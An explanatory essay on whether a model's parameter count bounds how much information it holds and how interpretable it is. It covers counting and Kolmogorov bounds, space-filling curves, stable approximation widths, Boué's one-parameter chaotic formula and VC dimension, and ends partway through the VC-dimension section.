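# Can a model with few parameters hide unlimited information, and what does that mean for interpretability?

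## What a parameter count is thought to tell us about a model

A model's parameters are the numbers that training or a person sets, while the model's form stays fixed. The straight line y = ax + c has two parameters, a and c. Large language models have hundreds of billions. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and many people also use it to judge how much a model can hold and how hard it will be to understand. Boué (2019) remarked in *Real numbers, data science and chaos* that practitioners, lacking a general theory of capacity for modern networks, often use the parameter count as a proxy for expressive power.

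Boué also gave a reason to distrust the habit of judging a model by its parameter count. A real number has infinitely many digits, and a short, smooth formula with one real parameter can reproduce any dataset to any chosen accuracy, whether the data are drawings, small photographs or recorded speech. One parameter is the fewest an adjustable model can have, yet people treat models with few parameters as the ones they can understand. Whether this is justified depends on what they infer from the count and on two things the count leaves out.

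### Parameters, decoders and precision

A model's *decoder* is everything that turns its parameters into behaviour: the formula, the architecture (how a neural network's layers connect), the activation functions (the simple curves that artificial neurons apply to their inputs) and the code that runs them. A parameter's *precision* is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a computer uses to store it, or that someone must know for the model to work. Common storage formats use 16, 32 or 64 bits. A model's *description length* is the number of bits needed to write down the decoder and every parameter at its precision. Two models with the same parameter count can have very different description lengths, because the count omits both precision and the decoder.

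*Interpretability* is harder to define. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) uses the word for methods that help people see why a model produced a given output. Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the term had no formal technical meaning and that authors used it for several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes it as ill-defined. Most of the arguments about size arise in mechanistic interpretability, the branch in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network.

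### Three claims, and who makes them

The *parameter-count argument* is any inference from "this model has few parameters" to "this model contains little" or "people can understand this model". It combines three claims of quite different strength. The *content claim* is that few parameters limit how much information a model can encode. The *length claim* is that few parameters guarantee a short complete description of the model. The *effort claim* is that few parameters make the model easy to understand. The effort claim needs separate support, because a model could contain little information and have a short description but still be hard to understand.

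An influential way of thinking about description length comes from work on very large networks. In June 2022 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, asked how anyone could understand a function when the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so nobody could understand even a modest image classifier by listing its responses. Olah considered restricting attention to realistic inputs but gave up on it because natural images still vary in so many ways. For example, any object might enter the picture from any side.

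Olah answers by comparing a neural network to a compiled program. Engineers reverse-engineer such a program by reading its code, not by tabulating what it does on every input. The code describes the program's behaviour without growing exponentially with the size of the input. A network's parameters correspond to the compiled code, and its architecture corresponds to the processor that runs it. The parameters are therefore a finite description of the network, however large the space of inputs.

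This is a modest length claim, and it depends on people somehow managing to understand the parameters. A parameter describes how one internal value affects another, so it means little until one knows what those two values represent. Olah rejected the effort claim. He expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and he warned against hoping for a short explanation. The argument requires the parameters to have finite precision, but not to be few. Olah did not need to state the precision requirement because every network on a real computer meets it.

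Lipton came much closer to the effort claim. He called the strictest sense of transparency *simulatability*, meaning that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Given an input and the parameters, that person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. This fits the common view that a linear model with most of its coefficients at zero is easier to interpret than one that uses every input. It also separates the size of the whole model from the number of steps in one prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can have a million end points at a depth of 20, yet any single prediction takes only 20 questions. A person can easily follow one prediction even though the whole tree is impossible to hold in mind.

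*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still uses simulatability as a criterion. It caps the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable, and it counts symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, as aiming at the same property. But Lipton did not think any type of model meets the criterion automatically, since a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Being able to simulate a model also doesn't guarantee understanding it, even when the model is very small. Boué's formula fits on one line, and a patient person could in principle carry out the arithmetic on a parameter thousands of digits long, but they would learn only the outputs, not the reasons for them.

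In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the effort claim that counts connections rather than all parameters. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the parameters on connections between neurons) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. OpenAI, where they worked, hoped that a network with few connections per neuron would be "simpler, and easier to understand". For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task and counted its connections. When the models performed equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense one.

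When Gao and colleagues increased the total parameter count but held the number of nonzero weights fixed, both capability and interpretability improved. Having more parameters, most of them zero, made the circuits easier to isolate. Gao and colleagues treated circuit size as only a proxy for understanding, and checked it by examining three circuits by hand. They chose these circuits for their apparent simplicity, but each took about a researcher-day, including the one for quotation marks, which had nine connections.

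In the comments on Lee Sharkey's 2024 research agenda *Sparsify*, a commenter named Ryan argued that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably cannot be much shorter than the network itself. A 10-terabyte model would need a manual of about the same size, or some 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten the manual a hundredfold, but that would still leave 100,000 books. Another commenter, Erik, shared the intuition, taking description length to mean roughly the disk space that the parameters occupy. Erik added that anyone willing to give up accuracy could get a shorter description by training a smaller model.

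Sharkey countered that the thing to be described is the network together with the data it processes. This is much larger than the network alone, so a description could be larger than the network and still count as compression. During the exchange he also came to prefer "description" to "explanation", because an explanation implies that someone understands it. If Ryan's estimate holds, only small networks can have short complete explanations, but the estimate doesn't guarantee that a small network has one people can follow.

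### The counting bound

The content claim can be proved if precision is finite and the decoder is fixed in advance. A parameter stored in b bits can take at most 2^b values, so k of them can take at most 2^(kb) combinations. The decoder turns each combination into one model, so there are at most 2^(kb) different models. The true number is often lower, since different settings can produce identical behaviour. For example, in the small networks of *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), one can rescale the neurons and get an exactly equivalent model.

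If a model has k parameters of b bits each, they can specify at most 2^(kb) different models. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses this "discretization trick" to treat an infinite family of models as a finite one. The logarithm of the number of models is what matters for learning. The Princeton lecture notes *Theory of Deep Learning* take log N as the effective complexity of a family of N models. This is close to the number of bits needed to specify one member, which is at most kb.

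This limits how much a model can memorise. There are 2^n possible datasets of n bits, and a model family that can reproduce all of them needs a different parameter setting for each. The total number of bits in the parameters, kb, must therefore be at least n.

Ten parameters at 64 bits each hold 640 bits, or 80 bytes, enough for about 80 characters of plain text. They can specify at most 2^640 different models, roughly 4.6 × 10^192. Boué considers a dataset of 1,000 points at 8 bits each, which is 8,000 bits. With a fixed decoder, the ten parameters can match at most one in every 2^7360 possible datasets of that size. Being able to match any of them would take 125 parameters at 64 bits, or a single parameter at 8,000 bits, about 2,400 decimal digits. Both options have the same capacity despite their different parameter counts.

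One drawback of the trick, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out, is that the answer depends on how the computer represents numbers. Suppose we pick the ten-parameter classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, and want to be 99% sure that its error rate is within 0.1 of the best in its family. By their bound, about 129,000 training examples are enough if each parameter is stored in 64 bits. If each is stored in 128 bits, the figure roughly doubles, though the formula has not changed.

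The decoder must be fixed in advance, because someone who writes it after seeing the data can put the data into the code and needs no parameters. A milder form of this problem arises in sparse networks, where the choice of which weights are zero also carries information. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, specifying the positions of the nonzero weights takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to the bits for its value. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, with weights of constant precision. In these networks, the value of each nonzero weight contributes only a constant number of bits, while its position can contribute a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the number of nonzero weights. Counting only the nonzero weights in k, and only the bits for their values in b, therefore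 underestimates how much information such a network can hold.

### The shortest description

The length claim has a matching bound, in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. One program that always produces a given model consists of the decoder's code followed by the parameters written out in binary. Its length is an upper limit on K:

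K(model) ≤ kb + (length of the decoder) + (a small term)

The small term covers the bits needed to mark where the string of parameters ends, so that the program is self-contained. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a bound of this form, taking the architecture as given. If a model takes C bits to store, its complexity is at most C + 2 log₂ C. For the ten parameters above, that is 640 bits plus about 19. The decoder may well take more bits than that. For example, a 2,000-character program at 8 bits per character takes 16,000 bits, 25 times as many as the parameters it reads.

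The bound works in only one direction, because a model with many parameters can still have a short description. A network with a billion weights, all equal to 0.5, is one example. Wilson uses this to explain how huge networks can still perform well on new data. The guarantee depends on the compressed size of the trained model, which can be small even when the parameter count is large. No procedure can compute K exactly for every object, but *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) notes that any compressed version of a model gives an upper limit on K, and that better compression gives a tighter limit.

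A counting argument also applies to Ryan's ten-terabyte manual. Fewer than one in a million parameter files can have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the file, because there are too few shorter strings. If training picked a file at random, the manual would almost certainly have to be about as long as the model. Training does not pick at random, so this estimate is a conjecture about trained networks, and a network with very regular weights could have a shorter manual. Erik suspected that the shortest program with the same performance would look nothing like a neural network. That program might be of little use to a human reader.

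The content claim therefore holds for a small model at ordinary precision, and the length claim also holds if the decoder is short. Neither bound covers how hard the model is for a person to understand. A network of 432 parameters takes up less than two kilobytes at 32 bits per parameter, yet ARC did not fully understand one of that size despite substantial effort.

### When precision has no limit

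All of this depends on b being finite. If a parameter is a real number with no limit on its digits, then 2^(kb) has no limit, even when k is 1. The proof of the content claim then fails at its first step, because the parameter can take infinitely many values.

With unlimited precision the bound no longer applies, but some one-parameter models still have limited capacity, because capacity depends on the decoder. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate their trick with a rule whose single real parameter is a threshold. The rule labels every number above the threshold positive and every number below it negative. There are infinitely many thresholds, but none of them can label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative. Further digits only move the threshold by smaller and smaller amounts. Boué's decoder magnifies the late digits until they determine the output, so it uses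 all of them.

The length claim has a more serious problem, because some models have no finite description. Every finite description is a string of symbols, and all such strings can be put in a single numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers can't be listed this way, so almost all of them have no finite description. A model whose behaviour depends on every digit of such a number has none either, so Olah's finite description does not exist for that model. Musat assumes constant precision partly because real-valued weights can store infinite information, which makes networks that use them more powerful than any ordinary computer program.

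One therefore has to answer three questions before drawing a conclusion from a low parameter count. Is the information in the values of the parameters, in the pattern of which ones are zero, or in the decoder? How many digits of precision could one drop before the model's behaviour changed? Can someone who has both the parameters and the decoder work out what the model will do, and why, without running it?

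## Space-filling curves: many coordinates in one number

In 1877 Georg Cantor found a way to put both coordinates of a point in a square into a single number by alternating their digits. For example, x = 0.271… and y = 0.845… become 0.287415…. Taking every other digit recovers x and y exactly. The same method works for a hundred coordinates if the merged number lists the first digit of each, then the second digit of each, and so on. The merged number contains all the information, and the decoder is a few lines of code that separate the digits.

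Cantor described the method in a letter to the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who replied two days later, pointing out a flaw, as Gouvêa (2011) recounts in *Was Cantor Surprised?*. Some numbers have two decimal expansions (0.1000… equals 0.0999…), and Cantor always chose the one ending in 9s. So no pair of coordinates produces 0.12010101…, because its digits in odd positions form 0.1000…, the expansion he excluded. Cantor wanted a perfect pairing between numbers and points, and he soon got one by replacing decimals with continued fractions, which represent each irrational number in only one way. The flaw doesn't matter for storage, because every point still has its own number.

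Dedekind accepted the new proof but complained of a "frightful, dizzying discontinuity" in the correspondence. The decimal version is also discontinuous, both when merging coordinates and when splitting them. For example, x = 1/2, written 0.4999…, and y = 0.3333… merge into 0.439393…. If x increases slightly, its digits begin 0.5000… and the merged number jumps to about 0.5303. In the other direction, merged numbers just below 0.5 begin 0.4999… and give a y close to 1, while those just above 0.5 give a y close to 0. A tiny rounding error in the parameter could therefore move the point from the top of the square to the bottom.

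### Peano's curve and Hilbert's

In 1890 Giuseppe Peano removed the jumps from the splitting step, producing the first *space-filling curve*, a continuous path that passes through every point of a square as a single number varies. Like Cantor, he sent the odd-placed digits to x and the even-placed digits to y, but he worked in base 3 and flipped some digits, replacing 0 with 2 and 2 with 0. He flipped a digit whenever the original, unflipped digits already sent to the other coordinate had an odd sum.

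For example, 1/3 can be written in base 3 as either 0.0222… or 0.1000…. Plain splitting sends the first expansion to the point (1/3, 1) and the second to (1/3, 0), on opposite edges of the square. Under Peano's rule, the leading 1 in the second expansion changes every 0 sent to y into a 2, so both expansions give (1/3, 1) and there is no jump between them.

David Hilbert's 1891 version is easier to picture. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into four equal pieces and the square into four quadrants, then matches them in order: lower left, upper left, upper right, lower right. Each quadrant shares a side with the next. It then divides every piece and every quadrant into four again, and so on indefinitely. The upper two quadrants repeat the pattern unchanged, while the lower two reflect it across a diagonal so that the path leaves each small square where it enters the next.

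Hayes (2013), in *Crinkly Curves*, points out that base 4 suits this construction, because each digit picks out one quadrant. Take the number 0.213 in base 4, which is 39/64:

- The first digit, 2, selects the upper right quadrant, where x and y both lie between 1/2 and 1.
- The second digit, 1, selects the upper left quarter of that quadrant, with x between 1/2 and 3/4 and y between 3/4 and 1.
- The third digit, 3, selects the lower right quarter of what remains, with x between 5/8 and 3/4 and y between 3/4 and 7/8.

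Every number from 39/64 to 40/64 lands in this last square. The curve enters it at the corner (3/4, 7/8), which is the position of 39/64, and leaves at (3/4, 3/4). Further digits select smaller and smaller squares, and an infinite string of digits selects a single point. The curve passes through every point of the large square, because each point lies in some nested sequence of these smaller squares. It is also continuous, because neighbouring pieces of the interval go to neighbouring squares, and the size of the squares shrinks to zero.

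### Points with several addresses

Hilbert's curve passes through some points more than once. In Hayes's example, the numbers 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 all map to the centre of the square. Any continuous curve that fills the square must have such repeats. Dedekind conjectured in 1877 that a one-to-one correspondence between spaces of different dimension must be discontinuous. Eugen Netto published a faulty proof the following year, and L. E. J. Brouwer proved the general statement in 1910.

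A short proof shows that no continuous map from the interval onto the square can be one-to-one. If one were, its inverse would also be continuous. Removing a point from the middle of the interval leaves two separate parts, but the square stays in one piece when the matching point is removed. A map that is continuous in both directions cannot turn two separate parts into one connected piece.

Peano and Hilbert made the decoder continuous, but the *encoder*, the rule that picks the parameter for a given target, still has jumps. For example, a target just below the centre of the square and slightly to the left has a number close to 1/6, but moving it slightly across the vertical midline changes the number to about 5/6. Every encoder must jump somewhere, because one without jumps would be a continuous one-to-one map from the square into the interval, which the same argument rules out.

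### What the precision costs

In Hilbert's example, three base-4 digits (six bits) fix x and y to three bits each. Knowing the number to within 1/64, which is (1/8)², places the point in a square of side 1/8. In d dimensions, locating the point to within e requires knowing the number to within about e^d.

Mathematicians express this with *Hölder continuity*. A curve is Hölder continuous with exponent α if changing the number by h never moves the point by more than C·h^α, for some constant C. Hilbert's curve has exponent 1/2, and its d-dimensional relatives have exponent 1/d. A larger exponent would make the point less sensitive to small errors in the number, but no curve that fills the cube can have one. We can prove this by cutting the interval into N equal pieces. Each piece covers a region no wider than C·N^(−α), with a volume of at most a constant times N^(−αd). The N regions must together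 cover the cube, so N × N^(−αd) cannot shrink to zero as N grows, which requires α to be at most 1/d.

Suppose someone wants to store 100 coordinates at 8 bits each in a single number. The accuracy of each coordinate is e = 2^(−8), so the single number needs an accuracy of about 2^(−800), which means 800 bits, or 241 decimal digits. This is the same total as before, as the counting bound requires. A standard double-precision number has 53 significant bits, enough for six such coordinates with five bits left over. Interleaving the bits of all 100 coordinates and keeping only the first 53 would preserve the leading bit of 53 coordinates and nothing about the other 47.

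### Requiring the parameters to vary continuously

Approximation theorists have studied the same puzzle for decades in the case of encoding functions. They start with a class of functions, an encoder that assigns n parameters to each function, and a decoder that turns the parameters back into a function. The scheme's error is the largest mismatch between any function in the class and its reconstruction.

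If the encoder and decoder can be anything, one parameter is enough to approximate every function in the class. The 2020 survey *Neural Network Approximation* gives a simple construction, which takes finitely many functions such that every member of the class is close to one of them, and runs a path through them all. The position along the path is the only parameter, and adding more functions makes the error as small as one likes. A theory based on counting parameters therefore has to restrict the encoder, the decoder or both.

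*Optimal nonlinear approximation* (DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, 1989) introduced the first widely used restriction. It requires both maps to be continuous, so small changes in the function can cause only small changes in its parameters, and small changes in the parameters can cause only small changes in the output. The smallest error that n parameters can achieve under this restriction is the *manifold width* of the class of functions.

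For functions of d variables with s derivatives of limited size, the manifold width shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/d), where n is the number of parameters. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(d/s) times as many parameters. With ten variables, that is about 1,000 times as many if only one derivative is limited, and four times as many if five are. DeVore and colleagues showed that splines, which are polynomial pieces joined at movable points, achieve the best possible rate for the classes they studied. For some ways of measuring smoothness and error, the proven lower limit stayed below this rate until Siegel (2024) proved a matching one in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*.

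The one-parameter case shows the idea of the proof. Two bumps of height h sit on separate parts of the domain, and we add them with weights u and v. The point (u, v) travels once around the square where the larger of |u| and |v| is 1. Every function on this loop has a peak of size h, and opposite points on the loop give functions f and −f.

A continuous encoder assigns a parameter value to each function on the loop. As f moves halfway around the loop, f and −f trade places, so the difference between their parameter values changes sign. Because the encoder is continuous, that difference must be zero somewhere along the way. At that point f and −f have the same parameter value, so the decoder gives the same output for both. The two functions are 2h apart at the peak, so the output must be wrong by at least h for one of them.

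The argument for n parameters uses n + 1 bumps. The loop becomes an n-dimensional sphere, and by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous encoder gives some pair of opposite points the same n parameters. For n + 1 bumps to fit in the domain, each can be only about n^(−1/d) wide. With limits on its first s derivatives, a bump that narrow can be only about n^(−s/d) high, and this height is the unavoidable error.

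The proof does not use the continuity of the decoder. It rules out Hilbert's construction because the encoder is discontinuous, even though the decoder is continuous. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) applies the 1989 theorem in this form to ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If the weights vary continuously with the target, a network needs at least a constant times ε^(−d/s) weights to reach an error of ε.

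### Requiring stability as well

Requiring continuity does not rule out some very fragile schemes. William Osgood constructed curves that never cross themselves but have positive area. Each point on such a curve has a unique position along it, and the map between points and positions is continuous in both directions, so one parameter encodes every point on the curve with no error. The argument from volume applies here too because the curve has positive area, so specifying a point to accuracy e still requires specifying the parameter to an accuracy of about e².

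Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, therefore required both maps to be not just continuous but *Lipschitz*, meaning that neither can magnify a difference by more than a fixed factor γ. They did so because, in practice, the information about the target function is noisy and the computer does not calculate the parameters exactly. This condition excludes both Osgood's curves and Hilbert's decoder, because a Lipschitz curve has finite length and so has no area.

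Under this condition, parameters behave much more like bits. Cohen and colleagues compared n stable parameters with a catalogue of 2^n functions, from which n bits can select one. If the stable scheme's error falls like some power of n, the best catalogue's error must fall at least as fast. They also proved a near-converse for error measured by root-mean-square distance: 26n stable parameters with γ = 2 can match the best catalogue's error to within a factor of three. Continuity alone gives no such general link between parameters and bits.

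*Neural Network Approximation* derives a version that is easier to calculate with. Suppose that all the parameter settings lie in a ball of radius 1, that the decoder magnifies differences by at most γ, and that the error is at most ε/3. Two functions more than ε apart must then have reconstructions more than ε/3 apart, and hence parameter settings more than ε/(3γ) apart. Only a limited number of such settings fit in the ball, so the number of functions in the class that are all more than ε apart is at most

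(1 + 6γ/ε)^n.

For a class with 2^800 such functions, the bound requires γ to be at least about 42 times ε if the model has 100 parameters, which is easy to satisfy. The required ratio rises to about 10^240 if the model has only one. The bound therefore allows a single parameter to replace 100, but only with a decoder that magnifies tiny differences enormously.

The derivation's only condition on the encoder is that the parameters stay in the ball. Mathematicians still use conditions of this kind. For example, *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) evaluates its method against *Lipschitz widths*, which limit the steepness of the decoder but not the encoder.

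Some specialists doubt that continuity is the right requirement. *High-dimensional nonlinear approximation by parametric manifolds in Hölder-Nikol'skii spaces of mixed smoothness* (2021) notes that many numerical methods are not continuous, and uses a measure based on the size of the catalogue instead. *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that stable widths assume the best possible encoder, even though finding the best parameters for a neural network can be computationally intractable. Stable widths therefore describe the best that any stable method could achieve, and training may fall well short of it.

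### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

For a neural network, the decoder is the architecture and the encoder is the training procedure. The decoder satisfies its half of the stability condition in a weak sense. *Neural Network Approximation* proves that a ReLU network is Lipschitz in its parameters when they stay within a fixed range, but the factor γ depends on that range and on the network's width and depth, and it can be huge. In a chain of 100 neurons that each double their input, a small change to the first weight changes the output by about 6 × 10^29 times as much.

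Some theoretical networks exploit this steepness. In a technique called *bit extraction*, a network stores a string of bits as the digits of one parameter. Successive layers double the number, read off its leading bit and subtract it. The survey uses this to build a network that fits about n² data points with a number of parameters proportional to n. The data must be of a restricted kind, in which each value is one more or one less than the last. For n = 10,000, the survey's formulas give about 20 million parameters for 100 million points. But to read the bits, the network uses a step with a slope of 2^(100,000,000), and the largest double-precision number is only about 2^1024.

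Cohen and colleagues consider functions of one variable whose slope is at most 1. Deep ReLU networks with n parameters can approximate any of these with error proportional to n^(−2), but no scheme with continuous maps can do better than n^(−1). The choice of weights must therefore change abruptly at some points as the target function changes gradually. Cohen and colleagues were unimpressed by the faster rate, since a space-filling path through the same functions needs only one parameter. They considered it essentially impossible to find the right point on such a path from data.

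It is less clear whether ordinary training is a continuous encoder. *Neural Network Approximation* left the question open for gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error by adjusting weights step by step, and noted that the answer depends on the step sizes and on when training stops. If the activation function is smooth, and the number of steps and all the random choices stay the same, each step depends continuously on the training data. The final result then does too, so this kind of training meets the 1989 condition. With ReLU, a small change in the data can change a step abruptly, because ReLU's slope jumps at zero.

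Stability is more doubtful. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), one of two copies of a network had its weights shifted by only 10^(−7) early in training. The two copies could end up so far apart that networks with weights midway between theirs performed substantially worse than either. This sensitivity faded later in training. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also reports high sensitivity to the initial weights, in experiments that separated it from the effects of random noise during training. Such sensitivity may even accompany efficient learning. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), the learning rate that took networks to 90% accuracy fastest was also one at which almost every starting point showed this sensitivity.

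These experiments disturbed the weights, not the training data, but a small change in the data also shifts the weights at the first step, and the same sensitivity could then magnify that shift. Trained networks therefore probably fail the encoder half of Cohen and colleagues' condition. Parameter counting can still be useful, because the (1 + 6γ/ε)^n bound doesn't need a stable encoder, only weights of limited size and a decoder that is not too steep. Real hardware also limits precision, since a network with 16-bit weights can't use an 800th bit.

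A person who sets a parameter by hand can calculate it from the data, as Cantor did, and write down as many digits as they need. This avoids both the search problem and the limits of standard number formats.

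## Formulas with one parameter that fit any data

In 1953 the physicist Freeman Dyson showed Enrico Fermi his calculations of how mesons scatter off protons. They agreed well with Fermi's measurements, but Fermi was not impressed. As Dyson (2004) recalled in *Nature*, Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculations used, and Dyson answered four. Fermi replied that his friend John von Neumann used to say, "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that with a fifth he could make its trunk wiggle. Fifty years later Dyson thought Fermi had been right, because no theory that left out quarks could have described mesons and protons properly.

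In von Neumann's joke, the number of parameters measures what a model can fit. Several people have taken the joke literally, and *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (Jin and Yuan, 2024) reviews their attempts. In 1975 J. Wei fitted an elephant's outline with a Fourier series, a sum of waves of different frequencies, and needed more than 20 parameters for a reasonable likeness. In 2010 Mayer, Khairy and Howard did it with four complex numbers. But a complex number is made of two real ones, and Jin and Yuan put the total at 20, counting the parameters set to zero.

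Jin and Yuan drew the elephant's face from the front, so that symmetry removed half the terms. They described the outline with eight cosine waves, four of which have a coefficient of zero. They admit that using four nonzero parameters is a weaker achievement than using four parameters in total. Their formula also includes the outline's average radius, which they took from the drawing. Specifying which four of the eight waves to keep takes about six more bits, because there are 70 possible choices.

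They also required the curve to belong to a widely recognised family. Otherwise, they point out, someone could define an "elephant curve" and draw it with no parameters. The same problem arises when someone writes a decoder after seeing the data.

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi published *One parameter is always enough*, which gave a short formula that can match any scatter plot to any chosen accuracy, provided the horizontal positions are whole numbers. Jin and Yuan dismissed his method as "a form of encoding" and therefore meaningless for their problem. It is an encoding closely related to Cantor's, but it puts the values one after another instead of alternating their digits, as Cantor did with his coordinates. Boué explained the method in more detail in 2019.

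### Reading values from a single number

Suppose the data are the three values 5/8, 2/8 and 7/8. At 3 bits each, they are 0.101, 0.010 and 0.111 in binary. Writing the nine bits in a row gives 0.101010111, which is 343/512, or about 0.67. This number is the parameter. Multiplying it by 8 moves the binary point three places to the right, so the whole part gives the first value, and the fraction left over contains the rest:

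- 343/512 × 8 = 5 + 23/64, so the first value is 5/8.
- 23/64 × 8 = 2 + 7/8, so the second value is 2/8.
- 7/8 × 8 = 7, so the third value is 7/8.

Boué simplifies this further by using the fractions themselves as the output. They are 343/512 ≈ 0.670, 23/64 ≈ 0.359 and 7/8 = 0.875, compared with true values of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.875. Each is less than 1/8 too high, because the bits that follow a value can never add more than that. With τ bits per value and a parameter β, the output at position x is

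2^(xτ) β, with the whole part dropped,

where x counts up from 0. The error is always less than 2^(−τ), so anyone who wants a closer fit can increase τ.

The basic step is the *bit-shift map*, which doubles a number and drops the whole part. Each application discards the leading bit and moves the others up one place. The map is a standard example of chaos. If two starting numbers share their first 99 bits but have unrelated bits after that, they stay close for dozens of steps but are unrelated after 99. This sensitivity lets the decoder reach the later digits. It also makes the decoder extremely steep, since reading the value at position x multiplies any error in the parameter by 2^(xτ).

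### The smooth version

Dropping the whole part makes the bit-shift map jump, which makes the trick easy to spot. Boué disguises it by using the *logistic map* instead. This map, originally a simple model of population growth, replaces a number z between 0 and 1 with 4z(1 − z). It is smooth, and its graph looks nothing like that of the bit-shift map.

The two are nevertheless doing the same thing. Write z as sin²(2πβ). Since sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ, one step of the logistic map gives

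4z(1 − z) = 4 sin²(2πβ) cos²(2πβ) = sin²(2π · 2β).

One logistic step on z therefore doubles β. There is no need to drop the whole part, because adding a whole number to β adds full turns to the angle and leaves the sine unchanged. After xτ steps, z has become sin²(2^(xτ) · 2πβ). Now call the starting value of z the parameter α. If β is at most 1/4, then 2πβ = arcsin √α, and the result is Boué's formula:

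f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α).

To find α, one converts each data value y to arcsin(√y)/(2π), which lies between 0 and 1/4. One writes each converted value in τ bits, joins the bits to make β, and sets α = sin²(2πβ). With τ = 8, the values 5/8, 2/8 and 7/8 become 37/256, 21/256 and 49/256. Joining them gives β ≈ 0.14485 and α ≈ 0.62346. If α is kept to enough digits, the formula returns 0.623, 0.247 and 0.870 at x = 0, 1 and 2.

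Boué's smooth decoder has an error bound 2π times larger than the plain bit-shift decoder's, because sin²(2πβ) can magnify an error in β by a factor of up to 2π. At 8 bits the error is below about 0.025, but at 3 bits the bound is 0.79, which is useless for values between 0 and 1.

Boué used the formula to draw animals, produce a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and make small colour pictures of aeroplanes, frogs and ships. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 values in total. At 8 bits per value, α needs about 24,600 bits, or 7,400 decimal digits, roughly three times as many as for his dataset of 1,000 points. At 8 bits per sample, sound at his rate of 11,000 samples per second would need about 26,500 digits per second. No standard number format is that precise, so he used a software library that can calculate with as many digits as needed.

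### What the parameter contains

The formula fits the data well but captures no pattern that could predict further values. Boué demonstrated this by encoding 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, in a parameter of about 760 bits, or 230 decimal digits. The formula reproduced all 95 and then produced random values within the same range, because it had used up the encoded digits and was reading whatever came after them. In the example above, the plain decoder's parameter has no digits left after the third value, so the decoder returns 0 from then on.

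Shortening the parameter also loses data. Boué's code encodes 50 random numbers at 8 bits each, which takes 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. Rounding the parameter to the 53 significant bits of double precision keeps the first six values and the first five bits of the seventh. The seventh value, 0.4376, is 01110000 in 8 bits, so it survives too because its last three bits happen to be zeros. The plain decoder then returns 0 for the remaining 43 values.

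Errors in the parameter do similar damage. Piantadosi left his parameters out of his paper because they ran to hundreds or thousands of digits, according to Marginal Revolution's *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018), and a single wrong digit soon produces a very different picture. The later the wrong digit, the more values survive. At 8 bits per value, a mistake in the 100th decimal digit leaves roughly the first 40 values intact and scrambles the rest.

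Anyone who has both the parameter and the formula can recover every value by putting in x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. They also need to know τ and the number of values and, for a picture, how to arrange the list into rows and colours, none of which is in α. But they need no key and no search, and they can see that each output is what it is because someone encoded it in α. A person who has only α would see a long string of random-looking digits. The formula therefore refutes the content claim for parameters of unlimited precision without making the model hard to understand. It does not explain the data itself, such as why a share price rose or fell.

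### A single parameter with infinite VC dimension

Statisticians already had a reason to distrust parameter counts, because one of their measures of capacity, the *VC dimension* (for Vapnik and Chervonenkis), doesn't depend on counting them. It applies to a family of classifiers, which are rules that label each point + or −. A family *shatters* a set of points if, for every possible labelling of the points, some rule in the family produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. The threshold rule, for example, has VC dimension 1, because it can label one number either way but cannot label two numbers in every possible way.

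Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of straight lines that divide a plane. Lines can separate three points in every possible way, provided the points do not lie in a row. They cannot do this for any set of four points. For example, if the points are the corners of a square and diagonally opposite corners share a label, no line can separate the two labels. The VC dimension is therefore 3. In d dimensions, flat boundaries have VC dimension d + 1, which equals their number of parameters, one for each coordinate and a constant.

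The VC dimension determines whether a classifier's success on the training examples is evidence that it will succeed on new cases. If it is finite, with enough random examples every classifier in the family will probably have about the same error rate on new cases as on the examples. If it is infinite, no such guarantee is possible. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe this equivalence as the fundamental result of statistical learning theory.

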